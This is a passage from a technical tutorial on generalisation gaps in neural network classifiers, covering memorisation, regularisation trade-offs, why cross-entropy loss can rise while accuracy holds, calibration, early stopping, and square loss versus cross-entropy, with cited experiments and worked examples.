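One way to measure the harm from memorising is to train the same network on images that it sees only once. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared two such runs. One network trained in the usual way, on 50,000 images for 100 epochs. Its twin had the same architecture and settings and took the same number of steps, but trained on 5 million different images in a single pass. The test error of the first network then splits into two parts:

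$$\text{test error}_{\text{reused}} = \text{test error}_{\text{fresh}} + \big(\text{test error}_{\text{reused}} - \text{test error}_{\text{fresh}}\big).$$

The difference in brackets is how much reusing images raises the test error, which the accuracy gap does not measure. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that for a network with no training error, explaining the gap is the same problem as explaining the test error.

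CIFAR-10 is far too small for this experiment, so the researchers made 6 million similar images with an image generator and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. The artificial images are close to the originals. A network trained on 50,000 of the artificial images correctly classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images.

Networks trained on reused images did about as well on new images as networks trained on fresh ones, even when the gap was large. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this with the soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, the soft errors after the two kinds of training were often within 3% of each other. Suppose a network has 99% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, and the same network trained on fresh images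 reaches 91% test accuracy. The gap is 9 points, but reusing images lowered test accuracy by only 1 point.

The experiment also suggests that some networks have larger gaps because they learn more slowly. A convolutional network and a fully connected one can both fit 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network does much better on new images. It also learns faster from images that never repeat. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network's accuracy on new images depends largely on how fast it would learn from unlimited data. On this view, the fully connected network has a larger gap mostly because it learns slowly, and making it fit the training images less closely would not fix that.

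The comparison is limited because Nakkiran and colleagues stopped both runs once the network with reused images got fewer than 1% of them wrong. After that point, this network has little left to learn, but the network given fresh images keeps improving, so more data still helps anyone who can train for longer. Their labels were also mostly correct, and they expect noisy labels to cause a lasting difference in ordinary test error, because a network that fits every label tends to reproduce the noise in its predictions, much as nearest-neighbour classification does.

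### When a smaller gap costs accuracy

If memorising does little harm, preventing it may have drawbacks and no benefit. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) give examples of this and of the opposite in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They trained randomly initialised convolutional networks with different strengths of weight decay on datasets including DTD (textures), EuroSAT (satellite images) and MINC-2500 (materials), and repeated each run with at least three seeds.

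| Training data | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, all | None | 99.3% | 34.1% | 65.2 points |
| DTD, all | 0.1 | 21.1% | 17.4% | 3.7 points |
| EuroSAT, all | None | 99.5% | 92.0% | 7.5 points |
| EuroSAT, all | 0.1 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 0.7 points |
| MINC-2500, all | None | 63.5% | 55.4% | 8.1 points |
| MINC-2500, all | 0.1 | 46.6% | 50.7% | −4.1 points |
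| MINC-2500, 10% | None | 65.3% | 33.9% | 31.4 points |
| MINC-2500, 10% | 0.1 | 59.1% | 41.6% | 17.5 points |

On the full DTD dataset, weight decay removed almost all of the 65-point gap but also halved test accuracy. Such a large gap suggests extreme overfitting, and the network had certainly memorised most of its training images. Weight decay reduced this memorisation, but it also stopped the network from learning patterns it needed for new images. Test accuracy fell on the other two full datasets too, although the figure for EuroSAT is uncertain because the runs with weight decay varied a lot. At a strength of 1, test accuracy dropped to 2.5% on DTD, 66.0% on EuroSAT and 26.4% on MINC-2500. These penalties were too strong for the full datasets, and a milder one might have done less damage or even helped.

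With only 10% of MINC-2500, the same weight decay penalty of 0.1 raised test accuracy by almost 8 points and lowered training accuracy by 6, so the network had overfit without it. The gap alone would not have distinguished this case from DTD, where the gap was twice as large but the penalty did harm.

Across the study's datasets and methods, networks with smaller gaps tended to have higher test accuracy. This link depends on high training accuracy, which the networks with strong weight decay lacked.

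The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, can also widen the gap without raising test error. Balsubramani trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers and found a loss gap of 0.52 to 0.58 with Lion, compared with 0.18 to 0.32 with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Lion's test error was still no higher than Adam's.

Lion's closer fit to the training images explains almost none of the difference, because all three optimisers brought the average training loss to 0.004 or less. Nearly the whole loss gap was therefore test loss, which can rise without any additional mistakes if a network becomes more confident in those it makes. In a separate comparison on a smaller network, plain gradient descent had the smallest loss gap but a test error of 11.5%, compared with 9.1% to 9.2% for versions with momentum, which had larger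 gaps.

### Small gaps in classifiers that learn little

Underfitting also produces small gaps in practice. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (Hasan, Roy and Nafis, 2025) tested nine standard classifiers on LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short political statements, each rated on a six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". The classifiers used only the words of each statement.

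XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, classified 99.9% of the training statements correctly but only 24.9% of the test statements. AdaBoost, which combines the votes of many very simple classifiers, scored 23.6% in training and 23.0% on the test. Its gap of 0.6 points was the smallest of the nine methods, and Hasan and colleagues attribute it to underfitting. The three methods with the smallest gaps also had the three lowest test accuracies.

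Hasan and colleagues treat a gap of more than 50 points as a sign of substantial overfitting, and suggest that the classifiers memorised names and campaign slogans. The training scores are good evidence of memorising, but the test scores do not show that it lowered accuracy on new statements. All nine methods scored between 21.9% and 25.7% on the test set, although their gaps ranged from 0.6 to 75.1 points. With 1,283 test statements, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

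The narrow range of test scores suggests that the wording of a short statement contains little information about its truth. The best earlier result that Hasan and colleagues cite, from a neural network, is only 27.4%. AdaBoost therefore underfits by at most a few points compared with the best known methods, and XGBoost's large gap arises mainly because it can easily memorise statements whose ratings are hard to predict.

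### A model in which good prediction needs a negative gap

In the examples so far, the best predictors fit their training data at least as well as new data, apart from small differences. Ranade and Sahai constructed a regression problem in which every good predictor of a certain kind must do worse on its training data than on new data. Each prediction is a number, and its error is the squared difference between it and the label.

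The simplest version has a single training example with label 1 and $d+1$ features. The first feature is the signal, with value $\sqrt{g}$, where $g > 1$. The other $d$ features are noise and form a vector $v$ with squared length $d$. For a new example, the label $y$ is random with mean 0 and variance 1, the signal feature is $\sqrt{g}\,y$, and the $d$ noise features $z$ are independent and random, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A perfect predictor would divide the signal feature by $\sqrt{g}$ and ignore the rest, but the learning algorithm is not given the signal's direction in the data.

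The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. This makes the weights a multiple $\eta$ of the training example, where $\eta$ is the step size. The squared length of the training example is $g + d$, so the prediction for it is $\eta(g+d)$ and the training error is

$$E_{\text{train}} = \big(\eta(g+d) - 1\big)^2.$$

For a new example, the prediction is $\eta g y + \eta\, v \cdot z$. Subtracting the label leaves $(\eta g - 1)\,y + \eta\, v \cdot z$. The two terms are independent, so their variances add up to the test error:

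$$E_{\text{test}} = (\eta g - 1)^2 + d\eta^2.$$

The first term is zero when the predictor gives the signal its correct weight, and the second comes from the noise features. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives the best step size, $\eta = g/(g^2+d)$. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

$$E_{\text{test}} = \frac{d}{g^2+d}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = \left(\frac{d(g-1)}{g^2+d}\right)^2.$$

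With $g = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the results for three step sizes are:

| Predictor | Step size | Prediction for the training example | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits the training example exactly | 0.00091 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Has the lowest test error | 0.0091 | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |

The exact fit is hardly better than always predicting zero. The noise features make up 1,000 of the training example's squared length of 1,100, so they account for 91% of the prediction of 1. On a new example they contribute almost nothing, because the new noise is unrelated to the old. That leaves the signal, which contributes only 9% of what it should. To give the signal nearly its full weight, the learner must take a step about ten times as large, which also multiplies the noise features' contribution to the training prediction by ten.

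The best predictor has a loss gap of about −81. Any step size that brings the test error below 0.5 leaves the training error above 5, so a compromise step size would still give a negative gap.

In Ranade and Sahai's physical interpretation, about 1,000 sensors measure the same quantity, each with a different, unknown sensitivity and a lot of noise. Someone records every sensor once for a reference object whose value is known to be 1. To estimate a new object's value, they multiply each sensor's new reading by its reference reading and average the products. The noise in the two readings is independent, so it averages out over many sensors. But if they apply the method to the reference readings themselves, each product includes the square of that sensor's noise. Squares are never negative, so they don't average out. If the noise variance is 10, the estimate for the reference object is about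 11 instead of 1, even though the method works well for new objects.

The effect also occurs with more than one training example. With $n$ examples, good prediction becomes possible once $n$ is much larger than $d/g^2$, but exact fits predict well only once $n$ is much larger than $d/g$. For $g = 100$ and $d = 50{,}000$, these thresholds are 5 and 500. The exact fit has a test error of 0.25 at 500 examples, while the best predictor reaches the same error with about 15 examples. Between the two thresholds, every good predictor has a large training error. Ranade and Sahai show that one pass of gradient descent with a large step size finds good predictors throughout this range, up to a logarithmic factor.

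The model is very different from image classification. It covers linear regression on artificial training examples whose noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and equally long, and these examples do not come from the same distribution as the test data. A companion paper reports the same effect when the distributions match. The result also applies only to linear predictors, and Ranade and Sahai describe a nonlinear method that avoids the large training error. The large error comes from predicting 10 instead of 1, so a classifier that used only the sign of the prediction would still classify the training example correctly. The model therefore gives no reason to expect negative accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10, but it disproves the general claim that good prediction requires a good fit to the training data.

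### Reading training and test accuracy together

Training and test accuracy together usually fit more than one explanation. The table lists common combinations, each with a check that can help decide between the explanations. It assumes that the test images come from the same population as the training images. None of the combinations shows that a network is robust to altered images.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Example (training and test) | Likely explanation | What to check |
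|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | High | 100% and 89%: Inception on CIFAR-10 with random crops | Some memorising, perhaps harmless | Does an earlier epoch or a stronger penalty give higher validation accuracy? |
| Much higher than test accuracy | Low, but above chance | 65% and 34%: 10% of MINC-2500; 99% and 34%: all of DTD | Much memorising, which may or may not do harm | Does validation accuracy rise with milder and stronger penalties, or with more data? |
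| Near 100% | At chance | 100% and 10%: random labels | Only memorising | Do the labels belong to the images? |
| Low | About equally low | 24% and 23%: AdaBoost on LIAR | Underfitting, or a task on which no method does much better | Does a more flexible model or a weaker penalty give higher validation accuracy? |
| Clearly below test accuracy | Any | 82% and 88%: the first logged epoch on Fashion-MNIST | Often a measurement effect | Does the gap stay negative after recomputing training accuracy in evaluation mode? |

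## Why test loss can worsen while test accuracy holds

With cross-entropy, the loss on held-out images can rise steeply while accuracy on the same images stays level or even improves. This matters because many people take the epoch at which held-out loss starts to rise as the start of overfitting. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026) trained a six-layer convolutional network for ten epochs. Over the last three epochs, training loss fell from 0.41 to 0.16 and validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.13, so the gap between them grew from 0.37 to 0.97. Validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%, which is about two standard errors with 5,000 validation images.

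The two measures can disagree because cross-entropy depends on how large the logits are, while accuracy depends only on which logit is the largest.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

The cross-entropy gradient described earlier, predicted probabilities minus targets, follows from substituting the softmax formula into the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(z,y) = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

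The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the first term subtracts 1 for the labelled class, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y].$$

For the labelled class, the derivative is $p_y - 1$. It is never zero with finite logits, because the exponentials of the other classes are positive and keep $p_y$ below 1. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the derivative has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. The gradient of the square loss does reach zero when the outputs equal their targets.

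The gradients of different examples can still cancel. If a training set contains the same picture labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, the two gradients cancel when the network gives each label a probability of one half. No such balance is possible once the network classifies every training image correctly. The probability of the labelled class depends only on the differences between its logit and the others:

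$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}}.$$

If every training image is classified correctly, all these differences are positive. Increasing the last layer's weights and biases by 10% then increases every difference by 10%, which raises $p_y$ for every training image and lowers the training loss. Each further increase lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises it. A penalty on large weights eventually stops this growth, and changes to the objective such as label smoothing and flooding also limit it.

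### How fast the logits grow

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives how fast logits grow in linear models, where they are weighted sums of the inputs. The simplest case has two classes and a single margin $u$. When $u$ is large, the loss and the size of its gradient are both about $e^{-u}$. The margin therefore grows at the rate $du/dt \approx e^{-u}$, which gives $u \approx \log t$ for large $t$, and the loss falls as $1/t$.

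Soudry and colleagues proved that the same happens on any dataset that a linear model can separate, as long as the step size is small enough. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, in which the smallest margin on the training set is as large as it can be for weights of a given length. Gradient descent ends up there because examples with small margins dominate the gradient. An example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a margin of 10.

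The weights approach this direction very slowly. Between step 100 and step 10,000, the training loss falls by a factor of about 100, but the weights only double in length. So training can still improve the predictions even when the training loss is tiny.

Test loss can keep rising as the predictions settle, because the weight vector keeps getting longer even as its direction converges. If the final direction misclassifies a test example, the example's margin becomes more negative in proportion to $\log t$, and its cross-entropy grows at the same rate. Soudry and colleagues show that one such example in the validation set is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit.

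For neural networks, the theorem covers only the training of a single layer, under restrictive conditions. It also depends on the optimiser, and Adam can converge to a different direction. But Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty, and it showed the same pattern. The gaps below are calculated from their figures, which use validation images instead of test images.

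| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Accuracy gap | Training loss | Validation loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 8.4 points | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 9.2 points | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 10.5 points | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 9.0 points | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 8.9 points | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
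| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 8.9 points | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the loss gap nearly tripled, but the accuracy gap hardly changed and the validation error fell by 3.5 points. Only 0.2 points of that drop came after epoch 400. A change that small could be chance, so the later epochs provide better evidence that long training did no harm than that it helped.

### A worked example with fixed accuracy

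Suppose a network for a two-class task gets 90 of 100 test points right by a margin of $m$ and the other 10 wrong by the same margin. A correct point has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A wrong point has a loss of $\log(1+e^{m})$, which equals $m + \log(1+e^{-m})$. The mean test loss is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m.$$

If the network also classifies every training point correctly with margin $m$, the training loss is just the first term. The loss gap is then $0.1\,m$, which grows in proportion to the margin, while the accuracy gap stays at 10 points. The table also gives the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts.

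| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 90% |

Raising the margin from 2 to 6 increases the mean test loss from 0.33 to 0.60 without changing any predictions. The loss falls by only 0.12 on each of the 90 correct points, because it was already close to zero, but rises by 3.9 on each of the 10 wrong points. The loss can rise even if accuracy improves. If the network also corrected three of its ten mistakes as the margin rose to 6, accuracy would be 93%, but the test loss would still rise from 0.33 to 0.42.

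The test loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, where the network's 90% confidence matches its accuracy. Beyond that point, larger logits still lower the training loss but raise the test loss.

Real networks change their predictions and their confidence at the same time. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by writing the logits as a scale multiplied by a direction. The growth of the loss gap is then exactly the sum of one part due to changes in direction and another due to changes in scale. Only changes in direction can change a prediction, and thus the accuracy gap.

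### Rising test loss in trained networks

It can be hard to tell from a rising loss curve what is happening to accuracy. For a textbook demonstration of overfitting in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a convolutional network to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. The network reached 100% accuracy on these images and 72.7% on 150 validation images. Validation loss fell to 0.456 at epoch 277, then rose to 0.573 by epoch 400. Birchfield gives the validation accuracy only for the final epoch, so the rise could come from new mistakes, greater confidence in old ones, or both.

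The network did overfit, and the better evidence for this is how two other versions of it performed. Adding flipped and rotated copies of the 12 images raised validation accuracy to 95.3%, and weight decay raised it to 84.0%. Both versions still fitted every training image.

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, found that a small minority of images causes the rise in loss. They recorded the loss of each validation image in four fully connected networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. As training went on, the loss fell for the vast majority of images and rose to extreme values for a few. Images drifting towards the boundary between classes could not push the average very high, because with two classes an image exactly on the boundary has a loss of only 0.69.

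Venter and colleagues counted an image as an outlier if its loss was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. A large majority of images were never outliers, and those with extreme losses at the end of training had usually been outliers for most of it. The average loss therefore mainly reflected a few images that the network consistently got badly wrong.

A rising loss can also accompany falling accuracy. Venter and colleagues trained 95 networks of different widths on 5,000 MNIST images until they fitted every label. After validation loss reached its minimum, the narrowest networks lost accuracy, as people usually expect when validation loss rises. Wider networks tended to gain accuracy even as their validation loss rose. Rising loss with rising accuracy was more common with larger networks, smaller training sets and harder images.

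*An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) also shows the effect of small training sets. It compares networks trained on 5,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images without dropout, augmentation or weight decay. The figures below are from the epoch with the best test accuracy.

| Network | Training images | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5,000 | 43.3% | 3.97 |
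| Fully connected | 10,000 | 47.5% | 6.59 |
| AlexNet | 5,000 | 55.7% | 4.17 |
| AlexNet | 50,000 | 76.5% | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 64.0% | 1.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 85.6% | 1.00 |

A network that guessed by giving every class a probability of 10% would have a loss of $\log 10$, or 2.30. AlexNet trained on 5,000 images had a higher test loss than that, although it classified more than half of the test images correctly. If its correct predictions added almost nothing to the loss, its mistakes had an average loss of about 9.4, equivalent to giving the true class a probability below one in ten thousand.

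For the fully connected network, increasing the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 images raised both accuracy and loss. Zhouluo used only one random seed, and the epoch with the best accuracy may come early or late in a run, so the individual losses are uncertain.

Loss can also worsen without hurting accuracy in language models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports models that kept improving on other tasks after their validation loss started to rise. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the correct answer has a lower loss than the alternatives, and the difference between those losses kept growing.

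### Calibration

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions that it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\big|.$$

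In the 90/10 example, the calibration error is about 2 points at a margin of 2 and almost 10 points at a margin of 6.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. In another 110-layer ResNet, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while test loss was rising. They concluded that a network can overfit the cross-entropy loss without overfitting the classification error.

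They also showed that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, removes most of the excess confidence. It divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen after training to minimise the loss on a validation set. This cannot change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the first ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. In the 90/10 example with a margin of 6, a temperature of 2.7 reduces the margin to 2.2 and the test loss from 0.60 to 0.33.

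Temperature scaling also makes networks easier to compare. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration, and that rescaling removes these differences.

The 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues does not hold for all current models. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated, but that training for many epochs still causes miscalibration, and fine-tuning can too. This fits the explanation above, because a model that sees each example once has less opportunity to fit its whole training set and then keep enlarging its logits. The 2017 finding still applies to small networks trained on CIFAR-10 for dozens of epochs.

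### The loss after normalising the weights

Normalising the weights themselves also removes the effect of scale. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (Liao, Miranda and colleagues, 2018) divides each layer's weights by their norm, a measure of their overall size. In the type of network it uses, this multiplies all outputs by the same positive number, so the predictions don't change.

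Liao and colleagues trained convolutional networks that all fitted their training labels but differed in test error. They varied the test error by first training some networks on partly random labels, or by starting them with larger weights. Before normalisation, training loss predicted test loss poorly. After normalisation, the relationship between the two was almost exactly linear. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, test loss was about 0.96 times training loss plus 0.08, so the two were nearly equal for these networks, whose losses were around 2.3.

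This near-equality is weaker evidence of good generalisation than it seems, because normalisation makes all the outputs tiny. In an MNIST network, it reduced the average largest output from 60.6 to 0.027. If the other nine outputs are zero, the cross-entropy is then 2.28 for a correct prediction and 2.31 for a wrong one. Even a network that got all training images right and 90% of test images wrong would have a loss gap of only about 0.02. One of the networks had learned random labels, so its training error was zero and its test error was at chance, yet its normalised training and test losses were almost equal.

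Although all the networks had zero training error, those with a lower normalised training loss generally had a lower test error. Normalising removes the effect of scale, so a lower training loss means larger margins relative to the size of the weights. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that suitably measured margins can predict the accuracy gap.

### Stopping on validation loss or on validation accuracy

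Early stopping means keeping the network from the epoch with the best validation score. Erkek and colleagues favour using validation loss as that score, while Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error. The choice hardly matters for Erkek and colleagues' network, which had its lowest validation loss at epoch 4 and its highest accuracy, only 1.1 points better, at epoch 6. But in Soudry and colleagues' table, the lowest loss is at epoch 50, and stopping there would give an error of 12.4% instead of 8.9%.

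Stopping at the lowest validation loss selects the network whose probabilities are best without further adjustment. This is useful when someone acts on the probabilities directly, for example by sending uncertain medical images to a doctor. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) supports this theoretically by showing that, for certain linear models with noisy labels, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time gives calibrated probabilities. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected loss becomes infinite, although the classification error may still approach the lowest possible.

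However, the lowest loss is a compromise between two kinds of error. Berta and colleagues split the expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. At a margin of 6 in the 90/10 example, the loss of 0.60 consists of 0.33 refinement error and 0.28 calibration error (rounded). In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minimums at different epochs, and neither was at its minimum at the epoch with the lowest total loss.

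Stopping at the highest validation accuracy selects the network that gets the most labels right, regardless of its confidence. This is the natural choice if only the predicted class matters. But with a few thousand validation images, many epochs may have accuracies within one standard error of the best, so the choice among them is partly luck.

Berta and colleagues recommend choosing networks by a third criterion, the validation loss after temperature scaling. Like accuracy, it ignores overall confidence, but it uses the full set of probabilities. They trained two kinds of network ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. After a final temperature scaling, this criterion gave a lower test loss more consistently than accuracy or the unscaled loss did.

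Validation accuracy gives a common stopping criterion for comparing the accuracy gaps of networks trained with different loss functions. If each network instead stops at its own lowest validation loss, the cross-entropy network may stop early because it has become overconfident, while another trains for much longer. Part of the difference between their gaps would then come from the stopping rule.

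## Replacing cross-entropy with another loss

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits of correctly classified images grow, so training has no natural stopping point. Researchers have tried losses that do provide a stopping point, require a wider margin, or penalise confident mistakes less steeply, often hoping to reduce overfitting. A new loss can shrink the gap by lowering training accuracy rather than raising test accuracy, so both are needed to judge the results.

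### Square loss

The derivative of the square loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{sq}}}{\partial z_k} = 2\big(z_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big).$$

The derivative of the squared error with respect to an output is positive when the output is above its target, negative when it is below, and zero when the two are equal. The target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so for the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the derivatives are 2, 2 and 0. A step of gradient descent therefore lowers the cat's logit towards 1 and the dog's towards 0, whereas cross-entropy would raise the cat's logit further. Once a network's outputs equal their targets on every training image, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

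This limits the loss gap. Suppose such a network also outputs exact targets on 90% of test images, but on the other 10% it outputs 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Each mistake has a square loss of 2, so the test loss is 0.2, and more training would not change it. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, the cross-entropy gap grew in proportion to the margin. The accuracy gap is 10 points in both cases, so bounded outputs give us reason to expect a stable loss gap, but not a smaller accuracy gap.

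Hui and Belkin (2020) made the broadest comparison of the two losses in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*. They trained networks for language, speech and vision five times with each loss, stopping when validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs. They kept the published settings, which other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate and, in tasks with many classes, the scale of the square loss. By their count, the square loss did at least as well as cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks. Most of its advantage was in language and speech. The table gives their average accuracies for the vision tasks and the gaps calculated from them.

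| Network and data | Square loss: training | Square loss: test | Gap | Cross-entropy: training | Cross-entropy: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network, MNIST | 98.3% | 97.7% | 0.6 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 1.8 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 95.9% | 4.1 | 100% | 96.3% | 3.7 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 100% | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.7% | 76.2% | 1.5 | 80.5% | 76.1% | 4.4 |
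| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 75.1% | 74.6% | 0.5 | 81.4% | 77.0% | 4.4 |

On MNIST, the gap with square loss is a third as large as with cross-entropy, but only because training accuracy is 1.2 points lower. (Test accuracies are low here because this network reads the pixels one at a time in a scrambled order.) With square loss, EfficientNet has the smallest gap in the table, but its test accuracy is 2.4 points lower than with cross-entropy, so it underfits. Where square loss has the smaller gap, its test accuracy is never more than 0.1 points higher than with cross-entropy.

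Both Wide ResNets fitted all their training labels, so the 0.4-point difference between their gaps comes entirely from test accuracy, which was higher with cross-entropy. The difference has a standard error of about 0.23 points, estimated from the spread of the five runs, so it is weak evidence for either loss.

Square loss does not reliably shrink the gap in other domains either. In Hui and Belkin's 14 language tasks, the gap was smaller with square loss in six, larger in seven and the same in one. In one of the seven, a network had to decide whether two sentences from news stories mean the same thing, after training on only 3,700 pairs. Its accuracy was 98.3% on the training set and 73.2% on the test set with square loss, compared with 92.5% and 69.4% with cross-entropy. Square loss gave a clearly better classifier even though the gap was larger, at 25.1 points instead of 23.1.

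With many classes, the plain square loss makes training slow. Hui and Belkin average the squared errors over the classes, so a network that outputs zero for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet already has a loss of only 0.001. They therefore gave the labelled class a larger weight $a$ and a larger target $M$:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{K}\Big(a\,(z_y - M)^2 + \sum_{k\neq y} z_k^2\Big).$$

With the ImageNet values, $a = 15$ and $M = 30$, the all-zero output has a loss of 13.5. ResNet-50 still needed 50% more training steps than with cross-entropy. MNIST and CIFAR-10 required neither the rescaling nor extra steps.

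#### Square loss on probabilities

Hui and Belkin apply the square loss directly to the logits, because putting a softmax layer before it seemed to impede training. Many older networks instead compare the target with an output between 0 and 1, such as $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a target of 1, the two derivatives are then

$$\text{square loss: } -2\,\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)^2, \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } -\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

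At $z = -6$, where the network is confidently wrong, the square loss has a slope of about 0.005 and cross-entropy has a slope of nearly 1. This version of the square loss has no minimum at finite weights, because the output never quite reaches 1. But the loss cannot exceed 1 per output, while cross-entropy can grow without limit on a bad mistake.

Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Visualising Basins of Attraction*, compared the two losses in networks of this kind, with a single hidden layer and no convolutions. To map the loss surface, they replaced ordinary training with walks from many starting points, moving the weights downhill in steps of random size. Both losses overfitted, with test loss tending to rise as the walks approached zero training loss. They concluded that cross-entropy is more prone to overfitting, and suggested that its steeper gradients lead into narrow valleys,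 where small changes in the weights change the loss a lot.

This conclusion rests mainly on loss values. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so it can have a larger loss gap than the square loss even if both networks make the same mistakes. The evidence from accuracy is much less clear. The table shows averages at the end of the walks on MNIST and on a set of 768 medical records for predicting diabetes. "Narrow" and "wide" refer to the range of the starting weights, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

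| Data, start and steps | Square loss: training | Square loss: test | Gap | Cross-entropy: training | Cross-entropy: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, narrow, small | 98.9% | 56.5% | 42.4 | 99.8% | 57.3% | 42.5 |
| MNIST, narrow, large | 96.6% | 60.8% | 35.8 | 98.4% | 61.8% | 36.6 |
| MNIST, wide, small | 87.4% | 49.5% | 37.9 | 95.4% | 52.4% | 43.0 |
| MNIST, wide, large | 75.0% | 47.0% | 28.0 | 70.1% | 44.3% | 25.8 |
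| Diabetes, narrow, small | 91.1% | 66.9% | 24.2 | 85.5% | 73.7% | 11.7 |
| Diabetes, wide, small | 85.4% | 74.5% | 10.9 | 83.5% | 69.9% | 13.6 |

In all four MNIST settings, the loss with the smaller gap also has the lower test accuracy. On the diabetes data, which loss has the smaller gap depends on the starting range. The test accuracies on MNIST are far below what even small networks reach after ordinary training. Bosman and colleagues evaluated MNIST in batches of 100 images, and the walks may have fitted too few images to learn the digits well. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks trained on full image sets.

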